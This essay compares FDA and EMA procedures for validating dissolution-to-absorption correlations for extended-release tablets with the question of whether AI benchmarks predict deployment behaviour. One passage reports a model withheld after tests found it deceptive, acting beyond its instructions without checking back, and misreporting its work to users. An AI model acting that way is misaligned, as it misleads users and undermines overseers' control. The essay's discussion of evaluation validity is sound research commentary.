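# Whether dissolution tests predict drug release in the body, and whether AI benchmarks predict behaviour in deployment

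## The two kinds of test and the decisions that rest on them

A dissolution test is a standardised laboratory procedure that measures how much drug a tablet releases into a stirred liquid over time. Drug makers use it to check their tablets, and regulators sometimes accept the result in place of a study in people. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. Companies, buyers and governments look at benchmark scores when they decide which models to release, pay for or regulate.

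Each test stands in for something slower and harder to observe. A dissolution test stands in for the course of a drug through a patient's body, and an AI benchmark stands in for deployment, the use of an AI system by real users, with real tools and consequences. Pharmaceutical scientists have argued since at least the 1980s about when a dissolution test can replace a study in human volunteers, and they now have a written procedure for deciding. AI evaluators are still working out an equivalent procedure for benchmarks.

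### A tablet in a vessel, and a tablet in the body

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the equipment in *Extended Release Oral Dosage Forms* (1997), its guidance for drug companies. An analyst puts a tablet in a vessel of liquid and stirs at a fixed speed. The tablet either sits in a small basket that rotates, typically at 100 revolutions a minute, or lies in the liquid while a paddle turns at 50 to 75. The liquid is water or a solution buffered to hold its acidity steady, preferably no higher than pH 6.8, which is close to neutral. If the drug hardly dissolves in water, the analyst may add a detergent.

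The analyst draws off a little of the liquid at set times and measures the drug in it. This gives a curve of the percentage of the dose dissolved over time. Tablets vary, so the FDA recommends testing at least 12 from each lot. A company setting pass limits for its product should choose at least three time points, one early, one in the middle and one late. The last is normally a point at which at least 80% of the drug has dissolved.

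When someone swallows a tablet, it swells or breaks up in the stomach and intestine and releases its drug, which dissolves in the gut fluid. The dissolved drug then crosses the gut wall into the blood, a step called absorption. Some of it may never cross, and the liver may destroy some more on the way. The body removes drug while more arrives, so the concentration in the blood rises, peaks and falls. Researchers track this by drawing blood from volunteers at intervals, and they usually summarise the curve with two numbers. Cmax is the peak concentration, and AUC, the area under the concentration curve, measures total exposure. A tablet that releases all its drug in an hour and one that takes all day may give the same AUC but very different peaks.

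An extended-release tablet releases its drug over many hours so that the patient can take it less often. One pattern that FDA mentions is a steady 5% of the dose every hour from the fourth hour to the twelfth. For these tablets, a dissolution test has a good chance of predicting how the drug enters the blood. If the drug leaves the tablet slowly and crosses the gut wall quickly, release is the slowest step, and that is the step the test measures. If the drug dissolved at once but crossed the gut wall slowly, the test would measure a step that had little effect on how fast the drug reached the blood.

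Two products are bioequivalent when the rate and extent to which the body absorbs the drug do not differ significantly between them, at the same dose and under similar conditions. To establish this, a company normally gives both products to volunteers and compares Cmax and AUC. This is slow and costly because the company has to recruit people, keep them under observation, take blood many times and analyse every sample. It may need another study if it moves to a new factory, buys different machines, swaps an inactive ingredient or makes bigger batches, since any of these changes might alter how the tablet releases its drug. A biowaiver is a regulator's permission to skip such a study. FDA wants a trustworthy bench test mainly to reduce the number of these studies, both before and after approval.

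The same apparatus therefore has two uses, which need very different support. In quality control, the maker only needs to check that today's batch resembles the batches people took in the original studies. FDA recommends limits of 10% either side of the average curve for those earlier batches, and describes this use as "without any in vivo significance". A batch can pass without anyone knowing how a 10% difference affects the drug level in a patient's blood. In prediction, the maker wants to know what the tablet will do in the body, which requires an in vitro-in vivo correlation (IVIVC), a mathematical model that predicts this from the dissolution test. These models come in several grades, and the most informative predicts the whole time course.

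Opinion on using dissolution tests for prediction shifted within a few years. A 1987 workshop co-sponsored by FDA concluded that the science did not yet permit consistently meaningful correlations for extended-release products, and that dissolution testing was useful only for process control, stability and minor changes. By 1993 another workshop had concluded that dissolution could be a reliable surrogate for bioequivalence testing. The test apparatus was the same, but researchers had more evidence that its results could predict a drug's performance in the body.

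### How an AI model gets a score

A capability benchmark measures what a model can do, such as answer graduate-level science questions or repair faulty software. A safety benchmark measures how a model behaves when something could go wrong, such as whether it refuses to help with a weapon or keeps to the task a user gave it. The looser term "evaluation", or "eval", covers benchmarks and less standardised tests, such as an expert's long interviews with a model.

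The evaluator gives the model each task, collects the output and applies the scoring rule. For multiple-choice questions, a program compares the chosen letter with an answer key. For programming tasks, it runs the model's code and checks the result. Conduct is harder to mark, so a person or a second AI model reads the record of what the tested model did and judges it against written criteria. The evaluator then averages the results across tasks. A capability score is usually the share of tasks the model got right, and a safety score is often the share in which it did the unwanted thing.

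A benchmark score is less reliable than it looks. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues point out in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) that a model can give different outputs for the same input on different runs. The score also depends on the instructions and tools the evaluator supplied. Testing on a large scale is expensive as well. Running HELM, a broad collection of benchmarks from Stanford, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones. Weidinger and colleagues contrast this with older language benchmarks, which a researcher could run on a laptop in a few hours.

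Benchmarks began as a way for researchers to compare methods. Weidinger and colleagues find that scores are now also used in release criteria, marketing, procurement guidelines and public policy. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), says that decisions about regulation, funding and deployment already rest on questionable readings of scores. Its leading example is GPQA, a respected set of hard science questions. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer similar questions, but companies have cited it as evidence that a model can reason, which is a much broader claim. Stanford HAI treats validity as how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score, so a benchmark can be valid for a narrow claim and invalid for a broader one. Similarly, a dissolution curve that is good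 for comparing batches may be worthless for predicting blood levels.

Laws are also making formal risk assessment part of releasing a model. OpenAI publishes a governance framework that explains how its safety practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act.

On 28 September 2026 the same company, OpenAI, confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The decision rested on alignment tests, which examine whether a model acts as its developer and users intend. The model showed what the company regarded as high levels of deception, and it went beyond its instructions without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within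 scope and authorisation", and also criticised how it reported its work to users (Prokerala, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*). The model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations of these points (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

A capability test can also delay a model's release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI could not rule out that a forthcoming Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. The concern was that people could misuse the model, whereas with GPT-6.1 Astra it was what the model might do unasked while working for an ordinary customer. That second concern relies on predicting a model's behaviour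 in use from its behaviour in a test, and it is reasonable to ask how good such predictions are.

### Predictive validity

Predictive validity is how closely test scores track the later outcome they are used to forecast. In *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, Scannell, Bosley and colleagues use the term "decision tool" for anything a drug company uses to choose among candidates, from cell cultures and animal tests to the deliberations of a management committee. They define a tool's predictive validity as the correlation coefficient, across many candidates, between the tool's scores and the candidates' eventual usefulness in patients. A coefficient of 1 would mean that the scores track usefulness perfectly, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship to it.

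Their main result is that small changes in this correlation matter a great deal when good candidates are rare. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 can improve the odds of choosing a good candidate more than testing 10 times, and sometimes 100 times, as many candidates would.

A calculation cruder than theirs shows roughly how this works. Suppose test scores and true usefulness jointly follow a bell curve, with both measured in standard deviations above the average candidate. A candidate that scores *s* on a test with correlation *r* will then have, on average, a true usefulness of *r* × *s*. For a candidate with a score of 4, which about one in 32,000 reaches, expected usefulness is 2 if *r* is 0.5 and 2.4 if *r* is 0.6. To expect 2.4 from the weaker test, the laboratory would need a candidate that scored 4.8, which only about one in 1.3 million reaches. Raising the correlation by 0.1 therefore gives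 the same gain as screening about 40 times as many compounds. At a top score of 3, it matches screening only eight or nine times as many, so the advantage grows with the size of the search.

The history of antibacterial drugs gives some support. According to Scannell and colleagues, researchers around 1930 tested a few hundred compounds in living animals and did better than researchers around 2000, who screened some ten million against isolated molecular targets. The later method was much faster but, on their account, worse at predicting which compounds would cure an infection.

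This quantity is very hard to measure, however. It takes hundreds of cases to tell a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence. Worse, the candidates that a tool rejects never reach patients, so nobody finds out which of them would have worked. The same problem applies to GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have been right to hold it back, but there is no record of how an unreleased model would have behaved in deployment, so the decision is not evidence for or against the tests that prompted it.

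A tool may also predict well only under certain conditions, which Scannell and colleagues call its domain of validity. They complain that drug researchers too rarely specify it. For decades, cancer researchers screened drugs on fast-growing cell lines. The drugs they found worked well against fast-growing cancers such as childhood leukaemia but did much less for most others.

How well the argument about rarity applies to AI depends on the decision. The argument assumes that fewer than about one candidate in ten is any good, and it is weaker once drugs enter human trials. A hospital choosing among five competent models doesn't meet that assumption. A safety team looking for a behaviour that occurs once in many thousands of conversations comes closer, although the rare thing it is looking for is a failure rather than a good candidate.

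### Who has compared the two

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio drew the parallel with drug testing directly in a 2026 essay, *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*. The essay ranks types of evidence on whether AI makes biological attacks easier. Arguments from first principles are the weakest, followed by evals and then uplift studies, which measure whether people with access to AI do better at a task, such as laboratory work, than people without it. Incidents or near-misses would be the strongest evidence, but SecureBio hopes never to have any.

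Evals hold their place in this ranking largely because they are cheap. Developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and rerunning it on a new model costs a fraction of that. An uplift study large enough to be informative costs millions and can fall behind the newest models within months. SecureBio calls evals "akin to in vitro studies in drug discovery", a compromise between mechanistic reasoning and full clinical trials. It acknowledges that answers leak into training data, that developers have reasons to shape results once rules depend on them, and that the connection between a score and potential harm is poorly understood. It finds low scores particularly useful, because a model that clearly lacks some piece of knowledge probably cannot pass it on. But wrongly clearing a model of biological weapons risk would do far more harm than a false alarm, and how far a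 low score can be trusted depends on how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's full ability.

The essay's analogy with in vitro work in drug discovery is looser than a comparison with dissolution testing. In vitro work helps a company decide which compounds are worth a trial, whereas a dissolution test with an accepted correlation can exempt the company from running the trial. SecureBio suggests tying benchmark results to human studies, which would be a step towards justifying a similar exemption for benchmarks.

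Weidinger and colleagues draw three lessons from the testing of cars, aircraft and medicines. First, measures must bear on performance in the real world. Second, testers must keep refining them, as car regulators did when they moved from blaming drivers to asking how well a car protects people in a crash and later, in Europe, how well it protects pedestrians. Third, someone must build institutions to do this work. They do not expect tests before release to catch everything, even for medicines. Reports collected after the rollout of COVID-19 vaccines revealed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, and led to a warning and adjusted dosing advice for males aged 12 to 17. At the time they wrote, AI evaluation had made little progress on the first lesson. By the end of 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with the system.

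They also give reasons for caution about the comparison. A tablet has one purpose, which its testers know, although doctors do prescribe drugs for unplanned purposes. Developers build general AI models to be open-ended from the start, which makes it hard to say what a test should measure. Long relationships between a user and a chatbot add risks that may develop over months.

That difference makes the task harder for AI, but it is still necessary because companies already use test results to decide whether to release models. What must a developer or a regulator show before a test may be used in place of evidence from actual use?

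## How a correlation between dissolution and absorption is built

The FDA answered that question in detail for extended-release tablets in 1997, when it published its guidance on correlations. Much of the groundwork was done between the sceptical workshop of 1987 and the more confident one of 1993. A 1988 article in the journal of the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets American drug standards, sorted correlations into levels A, B and C, labels scientists still use. Participants at a 1990 workshop described procedures for building and checking a correlation. According to the workshop's report, it was worth trying to build one for each product, even though the attempt would sometimes fail.

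Companies had begun to build correlations in the meantime. When the FDA surveyed applications for new extended-release products, it found 9 correlations in 60 applications from 1982 to 1992, and 9 in 12 applications from the year to October 1995. The later sample is small, and the counts don't show how well the correlations predicted. The agency thought nobody had properly defined the whole process, from building a good correlation to deciding how to use it, so it wrote the guidance to define it.

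In outline, a company makes several versions of a tablet, measures how each one dissolves and gives them all to volunteers. It then uses blood samples to work out how fast the drug entered the blood, and looks for one equation that links dissolution to absorption in every version.

### Versions that differ on purpose

The versions contain the same drug but release it at different speeds, usually slow, medium and fast. Marroum (2015), in *Role of In Vitro–In Vivo Correlations in Drug Development*, points out that it is always possible to find some relationship between a single version's dissolution and its absorption. Both curves start at zero and rise, so some equation will turn one into the other. The company wants to predict what happens when the tablet changes, so it has to test more than one version.

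The FDA accepts two versions of a tablet as a minimum and recommends three or more. One version may be enough if the tablet dissolves in the same way regardless of the liquid's acidity and the stirring speed, and if its dissolution curve equals its absorption curve.

The versions also have to differ enough in how they dissolve. The FDA suggests a gap of about 10% in the amount dissolved, which should produce a comparable gap in Cmax or AUC. Marroum recalls a product whose three versions dissolved very differently but gave bioequivalent blood levels. The company could not build a correlation because blood levels did not vary with dissolution. It could still use the results to justify wider dissolution limits for its batches, since tablets anywhere in that range behaved alike in people.

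It is harder to choose how far apart the fastest and slowest versions should be. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), in its *Guideline on quality of oral modified release products* (2014), recommends widely varying dissolution curves, because a company should use a correlation only to interpolate between versions that people have taken. If the company later decides to sell its fastest version, EMA advises testing an even faster one in volunteers, so that the product on sale has a tested version on either side. But a version at the extreme may release its drug by a different mechanism. A tablet with very little of the ingredient that holds it together might break up, while the others slowly wear away. One equation is then unlikely to fit them all, so EMA wants the versions to share a release mechanism, which limits how far apart they can be.

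In *Development of In Vitro–In Vivo Correlation for Upadacitinib Extended-Release Tablet Formulation*, Mohamed, Trueman and colleagues (2019) followed the whole procedure for a drug that treats rheumatoid arthritis. They made four tablets, each with 30 mg of upadacitinib and either 10%, 15%, 20% or 35% of a polymer that swells into a gel and slows the drug's release. The 20% tablet was the prototype for the product they planned to sell. In the vessel, the tablets took 6, 8, 10 and 16 hours respectively to release at least 80% of their drug.

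The analyst dissolves the usual 12 or more tablets of each version, with the same apparatus and liquid, and averages the results. The FDA wants the standard deviation among tablets of one batch to stay under 10% of the average. The test must also be able to distinguish between the versions. Marroum attributes many failed correlations to tests that could not. Adding too much detergent, for example, blurs the differences between versions.

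### What the volunteers contribute

Regulators accept only human data for these tablets, because animals absorb drugs differently. The study can be smaller than a bioequivalence study. The FDA had accepted correlations based on 6 to 36 people.

It recommends a crossover design, in which every volunteer takes every version, with a gap between doses for the body to clear the drug. People vary a great deal in how quickly they remove a drug from the blood, so if one group took the slow tablet and another the fast one, some of the difference between the two blood curves would come from the people. In a crossover study, the researchers compare blood curves from the same volunteer.

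In the upadacitinib study, 20 healthy men each took five doses, four days apart, and stayed at the clinic for about three weeks. Staff took blood 17 times for each dose, up to 72 hours after it, for a maximum of 1,700 samples. The average peak concentration fell as the tablets' polymer content increased, from 79 nanograms per millilitre for the 10% tablet to 73, 60 and then 46 for the 35% tablet.

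The fifth dose was an ordinary capsule that released its drug at once. Researchers include a reference dose, such as this capsule, an injection or a drink of dissolved drug, to measure how quickly the body removes the drug. The extended-release tablet is a poor guide to that, because drug is still entering the blood while the concentration falls. *Bioequivalence, Food-Effect Assessment and Exploratory IVIVC...* (Hernández Piña, Martínez Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with tamsulosin, a drug for an enlarged prostate. Its concentration in the blood halved about every 13 hours after fasting volunteers took an extended-release dose, but every 5.4 hours in published data from men who received it by infusion into a vein. The extended-release figure would therefore put the removal rate at less than half its true value.

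### Recovering absorption from blood samples

A drug's concentration in the blood depends on how fast the drug enters the blood and how fast the body removes it. Deconvolution separates the two mathematically and recovers the curve of absorption over time. The most common method, Wagner and Nelson's, dates from the 1960s. Margolskee, Darwich and colleagues (2015), in *Deconvolution and IVIVC*, found that 15 of 27 correlation papers from 2013 used it.

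It rests on simple bookkeeping. All the drug that has reached the blood by a given time is either still in the body or already gone, so adding those two amounts gives the total that has arrived. Dividing by the amount that will ever arrive gives a fraction:

*F*(*t*) = [*C*(*t*) + *k* ∫*C* from 0 to *t*] / [*k* ∫*C* from 0 to infinity]

Here *F*(*t*) is the fraction of the drug absorbed by time *t*, and *C*(*t*) is its concentration in the blood at that time. The elimination rate constant, *k*, describes how quickly the body removes the drug. If *k* is 0.2 per hour, the body removes drug at a rate of 20% of the amount present per hour, so it removes less as the concentration falls. The integral ∫*C* from 0 to *t* is the area under the concentration curve up to time *t*. Multiplying this area by *k* gives the amount of drug already removed, per litre of the volume in which the drug spreads.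 The integral to infinity is the total AUC, and multiplying it by *k* gives all the drug that ever enters the blood, also per litre.

In an invented example, *k* is 0.2 per hour and a volunteer's blood contains 0, 4, 6, 5 and 3 mg/L of drug at 0, 2, 4, 8 and 12 hours, after which the concentration declines exponentially at the rate *k*. The trapezoid rule, which joins the measured points with straight lines and adds up the areas underneath, gives an AUC of 52 up to 12 hours. The remaining tail has an area of 3 divided by 0.2, or 15, so the total AUC is 67, and *k* times the total is 13.4. At 4 hours the AUC so far is 14, and *k* times that is 2.8. Adding the 6 mg/L still in the blood gives 8.8, which divided by 13.4 is 0.66. The last column of the table shows how the same version might dissolve in the vessel.

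| Hours | Concentration in blood (mg/L) | AUC so far (mg·h/L) | Fraction absorbed | Fraction dissolved in the vessel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 6 | 14 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 5 | 36 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 12 | 3 | 52 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Between 4 and 8 hours, a quarter of the drug is absorbed even though the concentration is falling, so this absorption can't be read directly off the blood curve. The fractions absorbed and dissolved never differ by more than 0.02, so a plot of one against the other is close to a straight line with a slope of 1. The agreement at 12 hours is weaker evidence than it looks, because a decline at exactly the rate *k* means that no more drug is arriving, and the formula then has to give 1.00.

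*F* is a fraction of the drug that eventually reaches the blood, so it would still end at 1 if half the dose never got there.

In a real study, the analyst does this for each volunteer, averages the absorption curves for each version, and compares each average with that version's average dissolution curve. The analyst cannot compare individual tablets, because a tablet that a volunteer has swallowed cannot also be dissolved in a vessel.

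The Wagner-Nelson formula works only for a drug that follows a one-compartment model. Such a drug spreads so quickly that the body behaves like a single well-stirred tank, and the concentration in the blood shows how much drug is in the body. Many drugs instead pass slowly from the blood into other tissues and back. For these drugs, the formula wrongly counts drug that has moved into the tissues as not yet absorbed or already eliminated.

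Tamsulosin needs a model with two compartments. Hernández Piña and colleagues predicted its blood levels from dissolution data in several ways. With Wagner-Nelson, which assumes one compartment, the predictions were wrong by an average of 36% for Cmax and 72% for AUC. With numerical deconvolution, which instead uses the body's response to a reference dose (here the infusion), the errors were 7% and 5%. The choice of method can therefore matter a lot even with the same blood samples. But this was an exploratory comparison of two products that dissolved almost identically, so it doesn't show that numerical deconvolution would work for a tablet that dissolved differently.

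Even when the one-compartment model holds, Wagner-Nelson measures drug reaching the circulation, which happens after the drug dissolves in the gut. Margolskee and colleagues simulated 125 combinations of dissolution speed, absorption speed and movement through the gut. In each simulation, the drug dissolved in the laboratory vessel exactly as it did in the gut, so any mismatch had to come from the deconvolution. When the drug dissolved quickly but crossed the gut wall slowly, the Wagner-Nelson curve no longer followed dissolution. In one such case, the squared correlation (r²) between the two was below 0.7, compared with more than 0.9 for numerical deconvolution with a drink of dissolved drug as the reference. The drug in the drink also has to cross the gut wall, so that delay largely cancels out. The cancellation isn't exact, because a tablet moves some way down the gut before it dissolves,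 whereas the drink starts at the top.

Traditional deconvolution also can't distinguish a drug that the gut only partly absorbed from one that the gut fully absorbed and the liver then partly destroyed, as Good (2019) points out in *PBPK-based and Traditional IVIVC as Complementary Tools to Quality by Design*. Physiologically based models, which represent the gut and liver separately, can, and EMA says that companies may use one as an alternative.

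### Predicting blood concentration in one step

Convolution works in the opposite direction, from the arrival of the drug to its concentration in the blood. A slow-release tablet acts like a long series of tiny doses. Each dose raises the concentration slightly, and the effect fades as the body removes the drug. The concentration at any moment is the sum of what remains from all the doses so far:

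*C*(*t*) = ∫ *r*(*u*) × *w*(*t* − *u*) d*u*, from *u* = 0 to *u* = *t*

In this formula, *r*(*u*) is the rate at which drug enters the blood at an earlier time *u*, and *w*(*t* − *u*) is the blood concentration *t* − *u* hours after an injection of one unit of drug. The formula is correct only if doubling the dose doubles the concentration and the body handles a late dose the same way as an early one. A drug that saturates the enzymes that break it down would not meet the first condition.

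A company that starts with deconvolution still needs this calculation, because it wants to predict blood levels for a new tablet. Suppose that in the invented example the fraction absorbed equals the fraction dissolved. Running the Wagner-Nelson arithmetic backwards from the dissolved fractions then gives concentrations of 3.9, 5.8, 5.2 and 2.9 mg/L, compared with the measured 4, 6, 5 and 3 mg/L. The predicted peak is about 3% too low.

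In the one-step approach, the analyst writes equations for dissolution, absorption and elimination, and adjusts the unknown constants until the predicted blood concentrations match the measured ones. This approach is appealing because it fits the model directly to the measured concentrations, rather than to an absorption curve that researchers had to derive first.

*Two-step in vitro-in vivo correlations* (Sánchez-Dengra, González-García and colleagues, 2020) reports that the FDA recommends the two-step approach, while the EMA favours the one-step approach and regards deconvolution as a tool for exploration. The agencies disagree less than this suggests, because the FDA's guidance describes the two-step approach as the usual one but also allows convolution.

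Sánchez-Dengra and colleagues compared the one-step and two-step approaches on simulated data for three versions of a product. Both approaches could produce acceptable predictions when the rate of dissolution in the body was proportional, or nearly proportional, to the rate in the vessel, but only the one-step approach succeeded when the relationship between the two rates was curved. Real data support the one-step approach less strongly. *In Vivo Predictive Dissolution (IPD) for Carbamazepine Formulations* (Bermejo, Meulman and colleagues, 2020) reported slightly smaller errors with the one-step approach for an epilepsy drug, but the two-step errors were also within the accepted limits.

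### What each level keeps and discards

A Level A correlation predicts the drug's whole time course in the body from the whole dissolution curve. Both approaches can produce one. The relationship is usually linear, as in the invented example, although the FDA also accepts nonlinear ones. Level A is the type the FDA recommends and sees most often.

Level B reduces each curve to an average time. The analyst compares the mean time the drug takes to dissolve in the vessel with either the mean time it takes to dissolve in the body or the mean time it stays there. The average uses every measurement but loses the shape of the curve. A tablet that released its whole dose at the sixth hour would have the same mean as one that released half at the second hour and half at the tenth, but it would give the patient a much higher peak drug concentration. The FDA considers Level B correlations the least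 useful for regulation and rarely receives them.

A Level C correlation relates one dissolution measurement, such as the percentage dissolved in four hours, to one blood measurement, such as the peak concentration (Cmax). It ignores everything that happens before and after the chosen time. Marroum notes that it is popular with scientists who design tablets because it helps them choose between early candidates. It can also support a pass limit at that time point, but it is generally not enough to obtain a biowaiver.

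A multiple Level C correlation relates the amount dissolved at several times to the same measure in the blood. The FDA wants at least three times, from the early, middle and late parts of the dissolution curve. Together, these points capture enough of the curve's shape to support a biowaiver. The agency adds that a company with data this good can probably build a Level A correlation, which the agency would prefer.

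Rank-order agreement is weaker than any of these. It means only that versions that dissolve faster also give higher peaks. The FDA calls it qualitative and does not consider it useful for regulatory purposes. A biowaiver depends on how large a difference will be, but the ranking is the same whether the slow tablet's peak is 5% or 50% below the fast one's. The upadacitinib tablets showed perfect rank-order agreement, since those with less polymer always dissolved faster and gave a higher peak. But every standard linear model that Mohamed and colleagues fitted to the same data predicted peaks that were too low.

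EMA gives rank order a small role in quality control. A company has to show that its dissolution test can distinguish acceptable batches from unacceptable ones. A company with no batches that performed badly in people may check whether the test ranks its batches in the same order as the blood results.

### Rules against fitting the test to the answer

Nobody knows in advance which conditions in a vessel will best imitate a particular tablet's passage through the gut. The FDA therefore lets companies change the liquid, its acidity or the stirring speed at first, to bring the dissolution curve closer to the absorption curve. But if a company tries enough combinations, one will match a set of blood results by luck.

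The company must fix the dissolution test conditions before it evaluates the correlation, and it must use the same conditions for every version in the human study. Marroum extends this rule to every later use of the correlation. If a company established its correlation at one stirring speed and then tested a new tablet at another, the equation would no longer apply.

Tablets usually dissolve faster in the vessel than in the body, so analysts often stretch or shift one time axis to line up the curves. The same adjustment must also work for every version. If every version takes 1.5 times as long to reach a given percentage in the body as in the vessel, multiplying the vessel times by 1.5 lines up all the curves, and the analyst can do the same for a new tablet. But if the slow version needed a factor of 2 and the fast version 1.2, the analyst would not know which factor to use for a tablet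 not yet tested in people. The FDA states that different time scales for different versions indicate that there is no correlation. Marroum applies the same reasoning to the line that relates absorption to dissolution. If its slope depends on the version, the same amount dissolved can correspond to different amounts absorbed.

The single time scale can be a curve instead of a simple multiple. Mohamed and colleagues tried several other dissolution methods for upadacitinib, varying the acidity, stirring speed and detergent, but could not get a linear model to meet the FDA's limits on error. They returned to a standard method and used one curved time scale for all versions. In their fitted equation, 4 hours after a dose corresponds to about 3.5 hours in the vessel, and 12 hours corresponds to about 6.

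A curve with three adjustable constants, chosen after simpler models have failed, is flexible enough to warrant suspicion, so the researchers tested it by fitting the model to three of the tablets and predicting the fourth, the one with 15% polymer. The predictions were within 3% of its Cmax and 4% of its AUC. They then repeated the test, leaving out each of the other tablets in turn. When they left out the slowest one, the time scale shifted noticeably, so that 4 hours after a dose corresponded to about 2 hours in the vessel, but the model still predicted that tablet's peak to within 7%. This is reasonable evidence that the correlation is real, but all four tablets came from the same study, and a tablet made years later in another factory would be a harder test.

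If the fastest or slowest version doesn't fit the correlation, the FDA allows the company to drop that version and keep the correlation for the range that the remaining versions cover. The company can exclude inconvenient data this way, but it can then predict only a narrower range of future tablets.

A close fit is not enough either. Some of the straight-line correlations that Sánchez-Dengra and colleagues built without adjusting the time scale had an r² of about 0.97. But when they converted the fractions back into blood concentrations, the errors in Cmax and AUC were too large for either regulator to accept.

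## How a correlation is tested, and how often it passes

Regulators judge a correlation by its prediction error, the gap between a predicted and an observed value as a percentage of the observed value. If a tablet gave volunteers an average peak of 50 units and the model predicted 54, the error is 8%. The FDA looks at the errors in Cmax and AUC, the two numbers a company would otherwise compare in a bioequivalence study.

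In internal testing, the analyst predicts blood levels from the dissolution curve of each version used to build the model, then compares the predictions with the volunteers' results. In external testing, the analyst does the same for a version not used to build the model. This is the more demanding check, because the analyst has already fitted the model to the internal results. AI evaluators have a similar worry about benchmark questions that leak into an AI model's training data.

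### The limits on error

To pass the internal test, a correlation's predictions must have an average error of 10% or less for both Cmax and AUC, and no single version may be off by more than 15%. The analyst averages the absolute errors, so an overestimate for one version can't cancel an underestimate for another.

In external validation, a prediction error of 10% or less passes. An error between 10% and 20% is inconclusive, and the company has to test the model on more data to show the FDA whether it predicts consistently. An error above 20% generally fails, although the company may try to justify it.

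In this invented example, a company has built a correlation from three versions of a tablet:

| Version | Observed Cmax | Predicted Cmax | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 6.0 | 5.6 | −6.7% |
| Medium | 5.0 | 5.2 | +4.0% |
| Slow | 4.2 | 4.9 | +16.7% |

The average error of 9.1% passes, but the slow version's error of 16.7% exceeds the 15% limit. The FDA would call this result inconclusive and use an external test to decide.

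The observed peak falls by 30% from the fast version to the slow one, but the predicted peak falls by only 12.5%. The model therefore underestimates the effect of slower dissolution on the peak, which is what the company most needs to know.

The limits are easier to meet when the versions produce similar peaks in people. Suppose the three observed peaks were 5.5, 5.0 and 4.5, which is about the 10% spacing that the FDA suggests. An analyst who ignored the dissolution data and predicted 5.0 every time would have errors of 9%, 0% and 11%, and would pass. The same guess would fail with the peaks in the table. A reviewer would probably not accept a model that ignored dissolution, but a low internal error is weak evidence for a correlation unless the versions behaved very differently in people.

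Another weakness of internal testing is that more than one model may pass. *Analysis of Level A In Vitro-In Vivo Correlations for an Extended-release Formulation* reports two models that could meet the internal limits on the same data from three versions and 16 volunteers. If two such models disagreed about a new tablet, the internal errors would not show which prediction to trust.

### When a company must test externally

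The FDA expects an external test if the company built its model from only two versions, if the internal result was inconclusive, or if the drug has a narrow therapeutic index, meaning a small margin between effective and harmful doses. Otherwise, a successful internal test is enough.

For the external test, the FDA prefers a version of the tablet that releases its drug at a different rate from the versions used to build the model, whether inside or outside their range. Its second choice is a version that releases the drug at a similar rate but was made differently, such as with new equipment or in another factory. Its last choice is another batch of the same tablet. A company can use a version that it has already given to volunteers for another reason.

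Some of these options are much harder than others. If another batch dissolves just as the earlier one did, the model will predict the same blood levels. The test then mainly shows whether the blood results are repeatable, and very little about whether the model works for a tablet that dissolves differently.

Drugs with a narrow therapeutic index need the external test because a modest error in the predicted peak could hide a harmful dose. The FDA remains cautious about these drugs. *Predictive Biopharmaceutics* (Rege, 2026) describes an updated framework in which they can move into the highest risk category. For drugs in that category, companies need human studies to support significant changes, and may use a model instead only after rigorous validation. *Linking In Vitro Dissolution to In Vivo Performance of Extended-Release Drug Products* (Qiu, 2026) describes a narrow-index tablet whose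 correlation passed the internal test in one human study and the external test in a second.

### Upadacitinib, a clear success

The correlation for upadacitinib, the arthritis drug, passed both tests comfortably. Mohamed and colleagues, who worked for the drug's maker, AbbVie, built the model from three of the four tablets in their crossover study of 20 men and used the fourth, which contained 15% polymer, for the external test.

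| Polymer in tablet | Use | Observed Cmax (ng/mL) | Predicted Cmax (ng/mL) | Error in Cmax | Error in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Building the model | 75.9 | 78.6 | +3.6% | +3.7% |
| 20% | Building the model | 57.2 | 58.0 | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| 35% | Building the model | 44.0 | 44.6 | +1.2% | −6.2% |
| 15% | External test | 70.2 | 68.2 | −2.9% | +4.0% |

The concentrations are geometric means, which are a little lower than ordinary averages. The average internal error was 2.1% for Cmax and 3.7% for AUC, well below the 10% limit.

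The case for the model depends mostly on its Cmax predictions, because its small errors in AUC are weak evidence. Among the three tablets used to build the model, the highest Cmax was over 70% above the lowest, so predicting the same Cmax for all three would give an error of more than 25% for at least one of them. AUC varied much less. Ignoring dissolution and predicting an AUC of 474 for every tablet would give an average internal error of about 9% and a largest error of 13%, and that prediction would pass both the internal and external tests.

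The model also passed when the researchers held back each of the other tablets in turn. Mohamed and colleagues point out that regulators do not require this check. However, leaving out the slowest tablet raised the average internal error for AUC to 8.4%, and the errors for the 15% tablet, now used to build the model, rose slightly above 10% for both measures.

All these errors are in averages over the volunteers. Individual peaks for the 20% tablet had a standard deviation of about 17 ng/mL around an average of 60, so a doctor could not use the correlation to predict a particular patient's peak. But a company seeking a biowaiver only needs the correlation to predict whether changing the tablet would shift the group's average blood levels.

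### How often regulators accept a correlation

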